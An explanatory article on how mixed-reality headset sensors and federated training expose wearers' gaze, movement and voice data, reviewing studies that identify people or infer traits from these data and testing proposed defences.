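# Privacy risks of gaze, voice and body sensing on mixed-reality headsets, and what federated training protects

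## What a headset records and how federated training works

A mixed-reality headset is a head-worn computer that draws virtual objects into the wearer's view of the real room. Virtual-reality headsets replace that view altogether, augmented-reality glasses add a few things to it, and the term extended reality (XR) covers all of them. The picture has to change when the wearer moves, so the device continuously tracks the head and hands and, on many models, the eyes and face. Microphones also pick up the wearer's voice. The way people move and speak varies from person to person and changes with age and health, so the same data can help someone recognise a wearer or guess at things the wearer never disclosed.

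Companies can also use such recordings to improve machine-learning models such as hand trackers and speech recognisers. Federated learning, which Google researchers introduced in 2016, trains a model without collecting the recordings in one place. Each headset trains the model on its own recordings and sends back only the resulting change to the model. How well this protects privacy depends on what the sensors pick up, who already receives the data another way, and what an outsider can work out from the change alone.

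### The sensors

For the Vision Pro, Apple lists two main cameras, six outward tracking cameras, four eye cameras, a depth-sensing TrueDepth camera, a LiDAR scanner (which measures distance with laser light), four inertial measurement units, two light sensors and six microphones. Apple (2025) says a dedicated chip handles the input from 12 cameras, five sensors and six microphones, and that the delay between light reaching the cameras and light leaving the displays is 12 milliseconds. The Galaxy XR has a similar set of sensors. Samsung's *Get the Galaxy XR and accessories* lists four eye cameras, six cameras for tracking the head and hands, a depth sensor and six microphones.

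Mixed-reality headsets depend on head tracking. An inertial measurement unit measures acceleration and rotation, typically several hundred times a second or more. Its errors build up, so software corrects them using images from the outward cameras while it maps the room. *Understanding Extended Reality Technology & Data Flows*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), calls this "sensor fusion". Without the motion sensors, the virtual scene would move with the wearer's head, which can cause nausea. A headset with opaque displays also needs the outward cameras to show the real room. Those cameras film bystanders too, who have not consented and may not know that the device is recording.

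The outward cameras also track the hands. A neural network locates the joints in each image and builds a moving three-dimensional model of the hand, which the wearer can use to point, pinch and grab. Meta's Quest headsets normally track hands at 30 images a second, according to the trade site UploadVR, with an optional fast mode at 50 or 60 to match the flicker of the local electric light; Meta's developer documentation gives the same two figures. On the Vision Pro, apps at first received hand positions 30 times a second. A 2024 software update raised that to the display's refresh rate, typically 90, UploadVR reported. The higher rate addressed complaints about sluggish games, but it also tripled the number of hand positions that an app with access to hand tracking receives each second. The headset also tracks hand-held controllers, which contain their own motion sensors, so using them does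 not prevent hand movements from being recorded.

Cameras inside the headset track the wearer's eyes. They allow foveated rendering, in which the headset saves computation by drawing only the patch the wearer is looking at in full detail. They also let the wearer point by looking, animate an avatar's eyes, and help the device adjust the image to the distance between the pupils. On the Vision Pro, they also scan the iris to unlock the device. Eye trackers typically take 100 to 200 readings a second. Varjo's *Eye tracking* documentation lists 100 or 200 for the XR-4, a professional headset, depending on the software interface, and VIVE, HTC's headset brand, lists 120 for an add-on tracker.

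How much a wearer needs eye tracking depends on the headset. On the Quest Pro it is off by default, according to Meta, and an avatar without it looks wherever the headset points. On the Vision Pro, wearers normally select things by looking at them. The headset withholds continuous gaze data from apps but uses raw gaze data internally for selection and rendering, according to *EyeSpy* (2026), a paper on recovering gaze from rendering performance.

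Face cameras turn smiles, frowns and raised brows into movements of an avatar, and they need tens of images a second to do it convincingly. They are among the easier sensors to refuse. But according to Meta's *Natural Facial Expressions Privacy Notice* (2025), if face tracking is off and the microphone is on, software still animates the avatar's face using the sound of the wearer's voice.

Microphones take voice commands and carry conversation. Digital audio commonly has 16,000 to 48,000 samples a second. Microphones are the simplest sensors to turn off, because muting them disables speech but doesn't affect tracking. While they are on, they pick up more than the wearer's voice. Samsung's *Change the reality of work* advertises six microphones that separate a voice from background noise, which requires recording the background too.

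Pulse, skin, muscle and brain sensors are mostly add-ons. The University at Buffalo's *Physiological Sensing Equipment* lists a typical research laboratory setup, with a Varjo headset and a separate unit that measures pulse and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Skin conductance changes slowly, and the unit's frequency range ends at about 16 hertz. Electrodes for muscle or brain activity need faster sampling, commonly a few hundred to a couple of thousand readings a second. But a headset can pick up some body signals without a dedicated sensor. The Vision Pro senses the wearer's breathing rate during a meditation session and matches the visuals to it, according to AppleInsider's *New visionOS 2 updates are more significant than Apple initially implied*. Apple's sensor list doesn't include a breathing sensor, so the rate must come from sensors included for other purposes.

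That last case shows why a simple off switch is hard to design. One sensor serves several functions, and a function that loses its sensor often switches to another sensor. FPF goes further and says that some limits on collection may be impossible to implement, because core XR functions depend on extensive data.

### Raw and abstracted data

Apps usually receive numbers that the headset has computed from camera images of the wearer, rather than the images themselves. Most of the privacy argument depends on this distinction between raw sensor data, which a sensor records before any processing, and abstracted sensor data, which software derives from the raw data and passes on.

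According to Meta's *Eye Tracking Privacy Notice* (2025), software on the Quest Pro, for example, analyses images of the wearer's eyes (the raw data) to estimate where they are looking (the abstracted data), then deletes the images. Neither Meta's servers nor apps receive the images. An app can receive the estimate, which Meta elsewhere calls a set of numbered coordinates, if the wearer grants access. Meta's servers can receive it if, say, one of Meta's own apps needs to animate an avatar in a multiplayer session. After a crash, Meta's servers may also receive recent gaze estimates and the calibration data for the wearer's eyes, but not the images.

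Deleting the eye image removes the texture of the iris, which *Eye-tracked Virtual Reality* (Bozkir, Özdel and colleagues, 2023) compares to a fingerprint. The remaining gaze coordinates still record the path and timing of each glance, because the feature depends on them. Abstraction removes data the feature doesn't need, but it wasn't designed to remove what identifies the wearer, so whether it does must be tested by experiment.

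Abstracted data can still be detailed. *VR ProfiLens* (Jarin, Figueira and colleagues, 2026) counts the readings that developers can obtain through OpenXR, a common programming interface for headsets. Developers get seven numbers for the head (three for position and four for rotation), seven for each eye, seven for each of the 26 joints in each hand, and 64 for the face. For a wearer with bare hands, that adds up to 7 + 14 + 364 + 64 = 449 numbers at every reading, without any images.

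Companies usually keep raw sensor data on the headset, but not always. FPF notes that a headset may send raw sensor data to its manufacturer to improve existing functions, such as the placement of virtual objects. Federated learning could replace these transfers.

### Who can obtain the data

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026) review 134 publications on motion privacy in XR. They start from the assumption that nobody needs to break into anything to get a wearer's movement data, and they sort possible adversaries by their place in the ordinary flow of data.

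The device maker controls the sensors and the operating system. It receives motion data at full quality before any software protection can act, and it may decide whether that protection runs at all. Its public identity restrains it, because a known company that misuses its customers' data faces regulators, courts and bad press.

Further along, apps and other users receive live streams. An app gets its data through a programming interface. Another user can record an avatar on the screen and recover the positions of its joints from the video, and the person behind the avatar will probably never find out. These data are poorer because an app may receive only some of the channels, and a clip of an avatar may be short or show it from a bad angle.

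Holders of recordings get the data after the event, from research datasets, application logs or game leaderboards. This access can be almost impossible to trace when the data are public, and the datasets can be large. Ibragimov and colleagues mention one, assembled from public uploads, with recordings from as many as 105,000 people. Holders can use only what was recorded, which may lack some sensors or have a lower sampling rate.

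The scheme concerns motion, but it applies to sound with little change, since other users in a shared space hear the wearer's voice and see the avatar. One company can hold more than one position in the scheme. Meta, for example, makes headsets, publishes apps for them and runs servers that process gaze estimates.

Federated learning affects only part of this. It lets a developer train a model without collecting users' recordings, so there need not be a central store of them that could leak. Apps still receive the gaze data they need to run, and other players still see the user's avatar. A developer can also log all of the data while using federated training.

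### A round of federated learning

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard description of federated training, with phones in mind. It presents the method as suited to tasks where data from real use are better than any substitute, where the data are sensitive or large, and where ordinary use supplies the right answers for training. Headsets fit this description well. For example, a wearer who looks at a button and pinches has, in effect, labelled an eye image with the spot the eye was looking at.

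A model is a long list of numbers called weights. Its loss measures how wrong its predictions are on some data. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Training repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient. In federated learning, devices called clients do this training, and a server coordinates them.

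1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current weights, wₜ.
2. Each of these clients, k, computes on its own nₖ samples, which stay on the device.
3. Each client sends back an update.
4. The server averages the updates, counting each in proportion to its client's number of samples, and applies the average to get new weights, wₜ₊₁.
5. The server starts the next round from the new weights.

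The two basic algorithms differ in step 2. In federated stochastic gradient descent, or FedSGD, a client computes the average gradient gₖ over its local data and sends that. With n for the total number of samples among the participating clients and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, the server computes

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · Σₖ (nₖ / n) · gₖ

If every client takes part, the sum is exactly the gradient that the server would have computed with all the data in one place, so the method loses no accuracy. It is slow, though, because every step requires a round of communication. McMahan and colleagues assumed upload speeds of a megabyte a second or less, on devices that would take part only while charging and on Wi-Fi.

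Their remedy was federated averaging, or FedAvg. Here a client takes many steps before it reports. It splits its samples into batches of size B, moves the weights after each batch, and goes through all its data E times, which makes E · nₖ / B steps. A client with 300 samples, batches of ten and five passes takes 150 steps. It ends up with its own weights vₖ, and its update is the change, Δₖ = vₖ − wₜ. The server then computes

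wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ

In the original version, the clients return vₖ itself. The server can subtract the wₜ it sent out, so both versions transmit the same information. If each client makes one pass over its local data in a single batch, the change is −η · gₖ, and FedAvg becomes FedSGD.

McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging separately trained models works, using two small networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average performed badly when the networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. The server therefore sends everyone the same model at the start of each round of FedAvg. In their experiments, FedAvg needed between a tenth and a hundredth as many rounds as FedSGD.

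Take one weight and two clients. The first client has 100 samples, and its local training moves the weight by +0.4. The second has 300 samples and leaves the weight where it was, a change of 0. The server computes

(100 / 400) · 0.4 + (300 / 400) · 0 = +0.1

and a weight that stood at 1.0 goes to 1.1. The larger client pulls the result most of the way towards its own answer.

The example also shows how federated training can leak information. The second client receives the new model, sees that the weight rose by 0.1, and knows that its own change was 0. If it knows the sample counts, it can work out that the other client's change was 0.1 · 400 / 100 = 0.4. Either of two participants can recover the other's change this way by subtracting its own contribution, but with thousands of participants the same subtraction gives only the combined change of all the others.

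### Who could attack the training

In their case for privacy, McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the data that produced it and will generally contain much less, and that the server can discard it after use. The first claim is a theorem, but it offers little reassurance because it allows an update to contain all the information in the data. Their footnote describes a bad case in which a model has a separate input for each word in the dictionary, and a client sends the gradient over everything its user has typed. The entries for words the user never typed are zero, so the non-zero entries reveal exactly which words the user entered. The sum of many gradients is harder to attack in a dense network, where each sample affects most of the weights, though they note that attacks remain possible.

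Later writing is sometimes less careful. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) write in the background section of *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* that updates "do not reflect private or personal information about the users". This describes what designers hope for. Their survey of more than 200 papers on attacks and defences also covers leakage from gradients.

Several parties could try to infer private information from federated training. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol, but its operator studies whatever arrives, which in plain FedAvg includes each client's individual update. A malicious server departs from the protocol, for instance by sending one client an altered model designed to make the returned update more revealing. Another client cannot see anyone else's update but receives the shared model repeatedly and can compare successive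 versions, as in the example above. Someone who holds the finished model can test how it responds to chosen inputs, even if they took no part in the training. Defences differ in which of these parties they stop. Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, and differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the output.

Such an attacker usually attempts one of three attacks. Gradient inversion reconstructs training data, such as an eye image or a stretch of speech, from an update. Membership inference determines whether a given record or person was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive if, for example, the model was trained on data from patients with a tremor. Attribute inference deduces a trait that is not explicit in the data or the update, such as the wearer's age, health or accent.

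## Experiments on what gaze and movement reveal

The developer of an app that receives gaze directions and joint positions can try to infer facts about users directly from that data, without attacking a model's training. To measure how much can be inferred, researchers record volunteers, train a model on some of the recordings, and test its predictions on the rest.

### Eye movements and what was on the screen

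Eyes usually rest on one spot for a few tenths of a second (a fixation), then jump to the next in a few hundredths of a second (a saccade). People differ in how long their eyes rest, how fast they jump and how steadily they hold still, and have little conscious control over any of this. Some trackers also measure the pupil, which narrows in bright light and widens with mental effort or excitement. Earlier studies used eye data to infer fatigue, mental load, emotional state and personality type, according to *Exploiting the Uncoordinated Privacy Protections of Eye Tracking and VR Motion Data* (Aziz and Komogortsev, 2024).

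A developer knows what the app drew where the wearer looked, such as a handbag or a political poster, and this is a better guide to the wearer's interests than gaze direction alone. Knowing only that someone looked 15 degrees to the left for two seconds reveals little. A developer who knows how bright the scene was can also subtract the pupil's response to light, and any widening that remains is a better clue to effort or arousal.

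People are also easier to recognise when they all view the same content. In *Through the looking glass*, Patergianakis and Lambrinoudakis (2026) used a public dataset of 407 college-aged people who wore a headset that recorded their eyes 250 times a second during five tasks. In one task, everyone watched the same video for about 38 seconds. The researchers cut each recording into 200 slices of roughly a fifth of a second, described each slice by the speed and position of the gaze, and trained a small neural network to identify the person. On the video task, the network was right 96.61% of the time. Accuracy was lower on the other four: 72.11% for following a jumping dot, 68.33% for following a smoothly moving one, 57.37% for reading at one's own pace, and 43.82% for a task that made the eyes turn inwards and outwards. A random guess would be right 0.25% of the time.

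Patergianakis and Lambrinoudakis attribute the video's high score to its uniformity, since each slice shows how different people responded to the same moment. Uniformity can't be the whole explanation, because a smoothly moving dot is just as uniform. Viewers of a video can choose where to look instead of following a dot, and those choices may be what identifies them.

It is unclear how many people the 96.61% covers. The method trains on each person's first two sessions and tests on the third, but some of the 407 people can't have had a third session. The dataset has 5,020 recordings across five tasks, or about 1,004 sessions, and three sessions per person would require 1,221.

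### Recognising people by how they move

Most research on motion privacy is about recognising people. Of the 62 attack studies that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed, 49 tried to do this, while eight tried to infer demographic traits and eight tried to infer health or physiology. Head movement was the most common source of data, used in 40 studies.

The largest study used Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks to music with two sabres. Many players install an add-on that uploads their scores to a public leaderboard, along with a recording of their head and hands to prove the score is genuine. A model identified more than 55,000 of these players with 94.3% accuracy, according to a summary in *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Rack and colleagues, 2023). The paper also cites a 2020 laboratory study that identified individuals among 511 people with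 95% accuracy.

The 94.3% identification rate among 55,000 people is hard to explain away, but motion recordings contain traces of the equipment as well as the player. In their own experiment, Nair and colleagues used motion to tell which of two groups of controllers a player had, correctly 85% of the time, and which of two groups of headsets, correctly 76.7% of the time. If players tend to keep the same equipment, some of what identifies them may come from it. They would still be identifiable on their current equipment, but might be harder to recognize after buying a new headset.

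Jarin and colleagues report that BehaVR, their earlier identification study, recognised people across different apps and across different settings within one app. A company that receives motion data from both a game and a support group could therefore link a person's accounts on the two, even if they used different names.

### Inferring traits of strangers

An attacker needs an earlier recording of a person to recognise them, but can infer a stranger's traits using a model trained on other people whose traits are known. *VR ProfiLens* tests this attribute inference with the abstracted data that ordinary apps can obtain.

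Jarin and colleagues had 20 people use ten popular apps on a Quest Pro, including the social platform VRChat, two flight simulators, Beat Saber and Gorilla Tag. Each person supplied five to six minutes of data per app for each of four sensor groups: body motion (the headset and controllers), hand joints, facial expression and eye gaze, which took three to four hours per person. The researchers also surveyed participants on 48 traits and kept 29, dropping those that didn't vary, that too few people disclosed or that largely duplicated another trait.

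The researchers cut the recordings into one-second blocks and summarised each reading in a block by its maximum, minimum, mean, median and standard deviation. Body motion has 33 readings, so each second produced 165 numbers for body motion, compared with 1,820 for the hand joints. They then trained a separate model for each trait and sensor group on four-fifths of the people and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating the process until each fifth had been used for testing once.

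They report F1, a score that penalises both false alarms and misses:

F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false flags and FN the number of cases missed. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across seven groups of apps, in per cent. For height, a guess counted as correct if it was within 5 cm. The last column, calculated from the make-up of the sample, gives the F1 of a baseline that always predicts the larger group without using sensor data. If that group makes up a share p of the people, the score is 2p / (1 + p).

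| Trait | Body motion | Hand joints | Face | Gaze | Always naming the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 65–94 | 61–87 | 65–78 | 55–66 | 71 |
| Age (under 30 or not) | 63–70 | 63–83 | 65–88 | 39–63 | 79 |
| Ethnicity (Asian or other) | 51–73 | 61–80 | 78–86 | 42–69 | 79 |
| Height | 44–100 | 51–76 | 30–68 | 53–59 | – |
| Physical fitness | 65–86 | 63–82 | 45–65 | 38–67 | 67 |
| Anxiety | 65–87 | 54–82 | 65–82 | 51–66 | 71 |
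| Stress | 81–90 | 72–90 | 82–94 | 46–69 | 87 |
| Fear of heights | 59–81 | 65–85 | 55–73 | 37–62 | 69 |
| Organised or not | 70–95 | 67–90 | 76–97 | 48–66 | 89 |

Some of the most alarming scores are less so when compared with the scores for guessing in the last column. Stress scores reach 94, but about three-quarters of the people who answered that question said they were stressed, so always guessing "stressed" would score 87. Four-fifths of the sample described themselves as organised, and always guessing that would score 89. Predictions of gender beat guessing by a much wider margin, with body motion in Beat Saber scoring 94 against 71.

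Researchers can calculate F1 in more than one way. If the published scores average the F1 of both groups, always guessing "organised" would score only 44, and the results would be much more impressive. The results tables don't include a guessing baseline that would show which method was used.

The kind of app mattered as much as the sensor. In Beat Saber, where people stand, models could estimate everyone's height to within 5 cm from body motion. In the flight simulators, where people sit, the estimates were that close only 44% of the time, and the score for predicting gender dropped to 65. Standing height was among the most useful inputs for predicting gender, ethnicity, body mass index and fitness in several kinds of app. For stress and anxiety, the models relied more on how the head and controllers turned and moved.

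Combining sensors improved predictions of some traits. In the social apps, body motion and facial expression each scored 45 for predicting whether someone was prone to motion sickness, but together they scored 75. The researchers report that adding gaze made little difference. The fitness scores for body, face and gaze combined match the scores for gaze alone in all seven groups of apps, which looks like a copying error.

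Gaze did badly here, but that doesn't make gaze data harmless. A saccade lasts a fraction of a second, so five summary statistics per second lose most of its shape. The models also had no description of what was on the screen. Patergianakis and Lambrinoudakis used slices about a fifth as long, aligned them with a video that everyone had seen, and found gaze highly distinctive.

The sample is the biggest weakness. All 20 people were between 20 and 40 years old and had graduate-level education in computing or electrical engineering. Each person contributed hundreds of one-second blocks per app, but someone's height doesn't change from one second to the next, so for many traits there are effectively only 20 data points. There's no obvious reason height should predict fitness in general, but among 20 people it could do so by chance if the few tallest happened to be fit. Testing on people the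 model hasn't seen only partly guards against this, since they come from the same small group. Jarin and colleagues acknowledge that the number of participants limits how far the results generalise.

### A thousand Beat Saber players

In spring 2023, Nair and colleagues surveyed a much larger sample of 1,006 Beat Saber players about their background, health, habits and bodies, and with permission downloaded up to 100 of each player's public recordings. They used only the position and rotation of the head and two hands (21 numbers per frame), which even another player in a shared game could normally obtain. The model's input was the first 1,024 frames of each recording, or about 7 to 17 seconds depending on the headset.

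The researchers turned 50 traits into two-way choices, such as "never married" against everything else, and tested each on equal numbers of people from both sides, so guessing would be right half the time. The model made a prediction for every recording, and they averaged the predictions for each player.

On this test, the model got height right for 86.7% of players, weight for 85%, country for 81.7%, age for 78.3%, marital status for 73.3%, ethnicity for 70% and income for 68.8%. Accuracy was lower for substance use (64%), mental disability (63%), physical disability (62%) and political orientation (58%). For colour blindness it was 52%, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Of the 50 results, 41 were statistically significant (p < 0.05), compared with the two or three expected by chance.

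The model got the player's country right 60.3% of the time from a single recording and 81.7% of the time when it averaged over up to 100. A company that keeps logs for months can therefore infer a player's country much more accurately than a stranger who meets the player once.

These numbers are also generous in some ways. For continuous traits such as height, the researchers usually left out people in the middle, who are harder to classify. The answers were self-reported. And the model may often infer one trait from another. Marital status probably doesn't affect how someone swings a sabre, but age does, and older people are more likely to have married. Nair and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the leak is worrying whatever its cause. They are right about the player's privacy, but a guess based on age will be systematically wrong about young married people.

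Beat Saber was also one of the ten apps in *VR ProfiLens*, so we can compare the two studies on the same game. For gender, the study of 20 people reports an F1 of 94, and the study of 1,006 reports an accuracy of 63%. For physical fitness, the figures are an F1 of 86 and an accuracy of 55%, which isn't significantly better than guessing. Both traits split the small sample almost evenly, so the gap is too large to be explained by the difference in measures. Part of the gap may come from the methods. *VR ProfiLens* gave its models ready-made features such as maximum headset height, and over 80% of the players in the larger survey were male, which left few women to learn from. Still, we would expect a drop this large in a bigger and more varied group if the small sample had made the models look more accurate than they were.

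### What an accuracy figure means

An identification rate depends on how many candidates there are: 50% accuracy is no better than chance with two candidates but remarkable with 55,000. Suppose a system wrongly matches one stranger in 1,000. A search among 38 people will usually return no false matches, while a search among 55,000 will return about 55. In the 50 studies of defences that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed, the number of candidates ranged from 4 to 56,082, with a median of 61. Only one study in their whole collection measured how performance changed with the number of candidates. They recommend that all studies do this. It takes little extra work, since a study with 300 participants can repeat its test on random subsets of 50, 100 and 150.

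Most identification experiments also assume that the person being identified is among those already recorded. A real company may encounter someone it has never recorded, and its system then has to report no match rather than choose the closest one.

The time between training and test recordings also matters. Within one session, the headset angle, the lighting and the wearer's clothes stay the same, so a model can learn these things and appear to have learned the person. In *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default*, Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026) identified 36 people from close-up images of the eye with 97.7% accuracy. Using only six numbers that described the eye's position in the frame and the picture's brightness and contrast, they still reached 95.5%. With a simulated lensless camera, accuracy was 99.7% when frames were randomly divided between training and test sets, 96.7% when the test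 frames came from a separate block of time, and 91.5% with the largest possible gap between the two sets. These tests used only one sequence of images per person, so they don't show how accurate identification would be if the wearer took the headset off and put it on again the next day.

Rare traits cause a different problem. Take 1,000 users, of whom 5% have some medical condition, and a test that is right 80% of the time both for people who have it and for people who don't. Of the 50 people with the condition, the test flags 40. Of the 950 without it, the test wrongly flags 20%, which is 190. So there are 230 flags, and only 40 of them, or 17%, are correct. In general, if p is the share of people with the trait, s the share of those people whom the test flags, and t the share of everyone else whom it clears, then

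share of flags that are correct = s · p / (s · p + (1 − t) · (1 − p))

The overall accuracy is still 80%, lower than the 95% from flagging nobody. The test's F1 is 29 on these 1,000 users, but would be 80 on a group with equal numbers of positives and negatives.

Results from balanced groups don't carry over directly to real populations. Nair and colleagues' model correctly classified whether users had a physical disability 62% of the time. If it were equally accurate for users with and without a disability, and 5% of users had one, it would correctly flag 31 of every 1,000 users and wrongly flag 361. About 8% of the flagged users would have a disability, compared with 5% of all users.

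Flags that are often wrong about individuals still pose a privacy risk. In the 80% example, the flagged group has the condition at three and a half times the normal rate, which may be well worth paying for if you are an advertiser. An insurer or employer who acted on the same flags would treat 190 healthy people as ill, giving them grounds for complaint as well as the people flagged correctly.

### Protecting the streams before release

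The headset might prevent these privacy risks by altering the data before apps receive them. It could add random noise to positions, smooth out fast movements, send fewer readings per second, or mask identifying measurements such as height. The argument is that an app needs to know roughly where the wearer is looking and pointing, but can work without the fine detail that identifies people.

Sending fewer gaze readings per second might help protect privacy. Patergianakis and Lambrinoudakis suggest that 30 to 60 readings a second would be too few to capture the peak speed of a saccade, but warn that going too low can cause delay and motion sickness. It is uncertain how far the rate would have to fall, since other experimenters have recognised people from gaze at 90 readings a second.

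Aziz and Komogortsev tested what happens when a headset protects some data streams and not others. They used recordings of 38 people exploring virtual scenes in two sessions. To protect gaze, they replaced each reading with a weighted average of the previous 1.2 seconds. To protect movement, they used part of a published tool called MetaGuard, which adds noise to the height of the headset and the positions of the hands to hide the wearer's height and arm span. The noise satisfies differential privacy, with ε set to 1 for the head and 0.5 for the hands. They then trained a recognition model, originally designed for eye movements, on five-second stretches of data. Where the headset protected a stream, they trained the model on the protected version, as a determined attacker would.

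| Data the attacker receives | Correct identification, unprotected | Correct identification, protected |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 62.5% | 10% |
| Head | 60% | 38.9% |
| Hands | 42.5% | 54.4% |
| All three | 75% | 40.8% |

Aziz and Komogortsev put the rate for random guessing at 2.6%, or one in 38. But each round tested the model only on the nine or ten people held out from training, so guessing would more plausibly be right about one time in ten. By that standard, smoothing made gaze useless for identification, a better result than they claim. Masking height made head data somewhat less identifying. Adding noise did not make hand data less identifying, and the apparent rise in accuracy from 42.5% to 54.4% is probably luck, since results differed by 20 points or more between rounds.

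With every stream protected, the model still identified the right person 40.8% of the time, about four times the rate expected from guessing. This is probably because MetaGuard hides body measurements, such as arm span, but doesn't change habits of movement, such as the rhythm of a person's reach.

Partial protection was less effective. When the headset smoothed gaze but left head and hand data unchanged, identification was 72.5%, nearly the same as with no protection, because the model used the other streams. With movement protected and gaze unprotected, identification was 48.9%. Aziz and Komogortsev think the model made little use of gaze in that case, since it received nine movement values for every two gaze values, so the lower figure may not mean that protecting movement matters more. An attacker could get around this imbalance by training on gaze alone, which gave 62.5%.

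With so few people, the exact percentages aren't very reliable, and the paper tested only one model with one defence per stream. A better motion defence might change the result. But whatever the exact numbers, eye and body data come from the same person at the same moment, so a defence for one stream protects the wearer's identity only if none of the other data shared with it reveals that identity. Withholding gaze doesn't solve this problem, and some attacks on commercial headsets recover gaze without permission.

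Another proposal is to stop the camera from taking a recognisable picture. A lensless camera has a patterned mask instead of a lens. Its images look like a blur to a person, but software can still estimate gaze from them. When Vimalkanth and Mitra simulated one, identification fell only from 97.7% with ordinary eye images to 96.7%. Compressing a neural network's description of the blurred image to eight numbers still left identification at 93.2%. Six numbers about position and brightness do almost as well, so the experiment can't show that the blur preserves anything distinctive about the eye itself. It does show that a machine can tell people apart using images that look meaningless to a person. The simulated camera used the same known mask for everyone, and a secret mask that varied between devices might protect wearers better.

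Coarsening the output worked better than blurring the input. Identification was 72.6% when the system released an exact gaze direction and 38.1% when it released only which of 128 cells the gaze fell in, against 2.8% for guessing. The average error in gaze direction rose only from 7.14 to 7.43 degrees, but this was because the system was already inaccurate. The cells are about 6 degrees wide and 7.5 degrees high, so rounding to the centre of a cell typically introduces an error of two to three degrees. That adds little to an existing error of 7 degrees, but it would be the main source of error in a tracker accurate to one degree, and would make small buttons hard to select by looking. The protection also weakened slightly over time. In a separate test, combining 25 successive cells raised identification from 34% to 39.9%.

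The wider literature on defences is hard to judge because many studies assume that the attacker doesn't know the data have been altered. Ibragimov and colleagues call such attackers "oblivious". They call attackers "adaptive" if they know how the defence works and can retrain on altered data or switch to an unprotected stream. Adaptive attackers consistently do better, but of the 50 studies of defences, 26 tested only oblivious attackers, 11 tested only adaptive ones, and five tested both. A company whose business depends on data would surely notice if the data changed, so results against oblivious attackers are weak evidence of how well a defence works in this most important case.

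Most of these defences also do not limit the device maker's own access. Only three of the 50 studies tried to change what the sensors pick up, which wearers might do by covering the eye cameras or wearing different shoes to alter their gait. Such measures cause the wearer discomfort or worsen tracking. Of the 30 studies whose defences would run while the headset is in use, only ten tested them with users, so there is little evidence about how much noise or smoothing wearers would tolerate.

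## Experiments on what voice and body signals reveal

Defences that blur gaze and movement don't protect audio. A headset's microphones pick up both what the wearer says and how they say it, and these need different protections. Transcribing speech discards the voice, and software can disguise it, but both methods leave the words intact.

A voice recording can reveal what a person mentions, such as an address or a diagnosis, along with information the speaker didn't choose to give. The size and shape of the throat and mouth affect the sound of the voice, upbringing and first language shape the accent, and age and some illnesses change how people speak. Speaker-recognition software reduces a recording to a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is similar whenever the same person talks. Comparing embeddings can identify a speaker whatever the words are.

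### What a few seconds of voice reveal

In *Vox-Profile*, Feng, Lee and colleagues (2025) adapted existing speech models to more than 15 public datasets of English speech to find out which other traits a voice reveals. They used clips of 3 to 15 seconds because they judged shorter ones too brief for reliable estimates. The table gives the best result from any single model.

| Trait | Possible answers | Best result |
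|---|---|---|
| Sex | Male, female | 98.0% correct |
| Broad accent | North America, British Isles, other | 92.9% correct |
| Narrow accent | 16 regions or language backgrounds | 75.8% correct |
| Speech flow | Fluent, disfluent | 80.7% correct |
| Age | Under 30, 30 to 60, over 60 | 69.5% correct |
| Emotion | Nine, including "neutral" and "other" | F1 of 42 |

Accent may be the most revealing of these, since the 16 accent groups narrow down where a speaker grew up or which language they learned first. Accent isn't the same as nationality, which Feng and colleagues say speech alone can't reliably reveal. The result for speech flow is weaker evidence about speech disorders than it looks, because a clip counts as disfluent if it contains either a blocked or repeated sound, as in a stutter, or an "um". Someone would need many clips of the same person to tell a stutter from ordinary hesitation.

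These models need training for each trait, but anyone can now ask an audio language model, a chatbot that accepts sound, about a speaker's traits in plain words. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of these chatbots on 22,064 clips, mostly from public lectures. The nine models it classes as open-source identified gender correctly 92.9% of the time on average. Scores for other traits were much lower: 43% for health, 31% for age, and about 26% for income and accent.

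Some of those scores may depend little on the speaker's voice. MERaLiON had the second-best result for income, 51.7%, but Wang and colleagues found that the distribution of its answers was almost identical when the audio was empty. On health, eight of the nine open-source models scored between 45.7% and 49.6%. Such different models would score this similarly if they all gave most speakers the same answer. Illness may still be detectable from the voice. Earlier researchers trained specialised models to detect Parkinson's disease this way, and a general chatbot's failure is weak evidence of what those models can do.

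To separate the voice from the words, the researchers also gave the models transcripts alone. Accuracy fell below random guessing, which they take as proof that the models had been using the voice. But models that guessed at random should have matched that baseline, so the lower score suggests that they often declined to answer or said they couldn't tell. The control shows that the models got little from the words, but the words may still have contained information that the models didn't use.

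Refusals also make the other results harder to interpret. GPT-4o-Audio declined every question about weight and 94% of those about income, so its near-zero accuracy on these questions reflects its training rather than any limit on what it could infer. Adding an instruction not to infer personal attributes raised the average refusal rate across six models from 28% to almost 100% for income, but left it below 1% for gender. A company that holds the recording can get around a model's refusals by using another model or training its own.

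### Bystanders

*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) treats leakage about background speakers and their surroundings as a separate risk from leakage about the main speaker. The distinction makes sense because audio language models receive everything in a recording, while only one of the people recorded may have agreed to it. A colleague at the next desk can't read the privacy notice, mute the microphone or take the headset off, as the wearer can.

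One remedy is to strip speech from the audio before storing or analysing it, since a device that only has to recognise a doorbell doesn't need the words. *FeatureSense* (2025) reports a test of several such filters on 5,000 files from Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of speech. After filtering, simple classifiers could still tell men from women, teenagers from people in their seventies, and American from Indian speakers. These are easy comparisons, and the last one, which the paper calls ethnicity, may largely be a test of accent. Even so, filters that hide what people say can leave some of their traits detectable.

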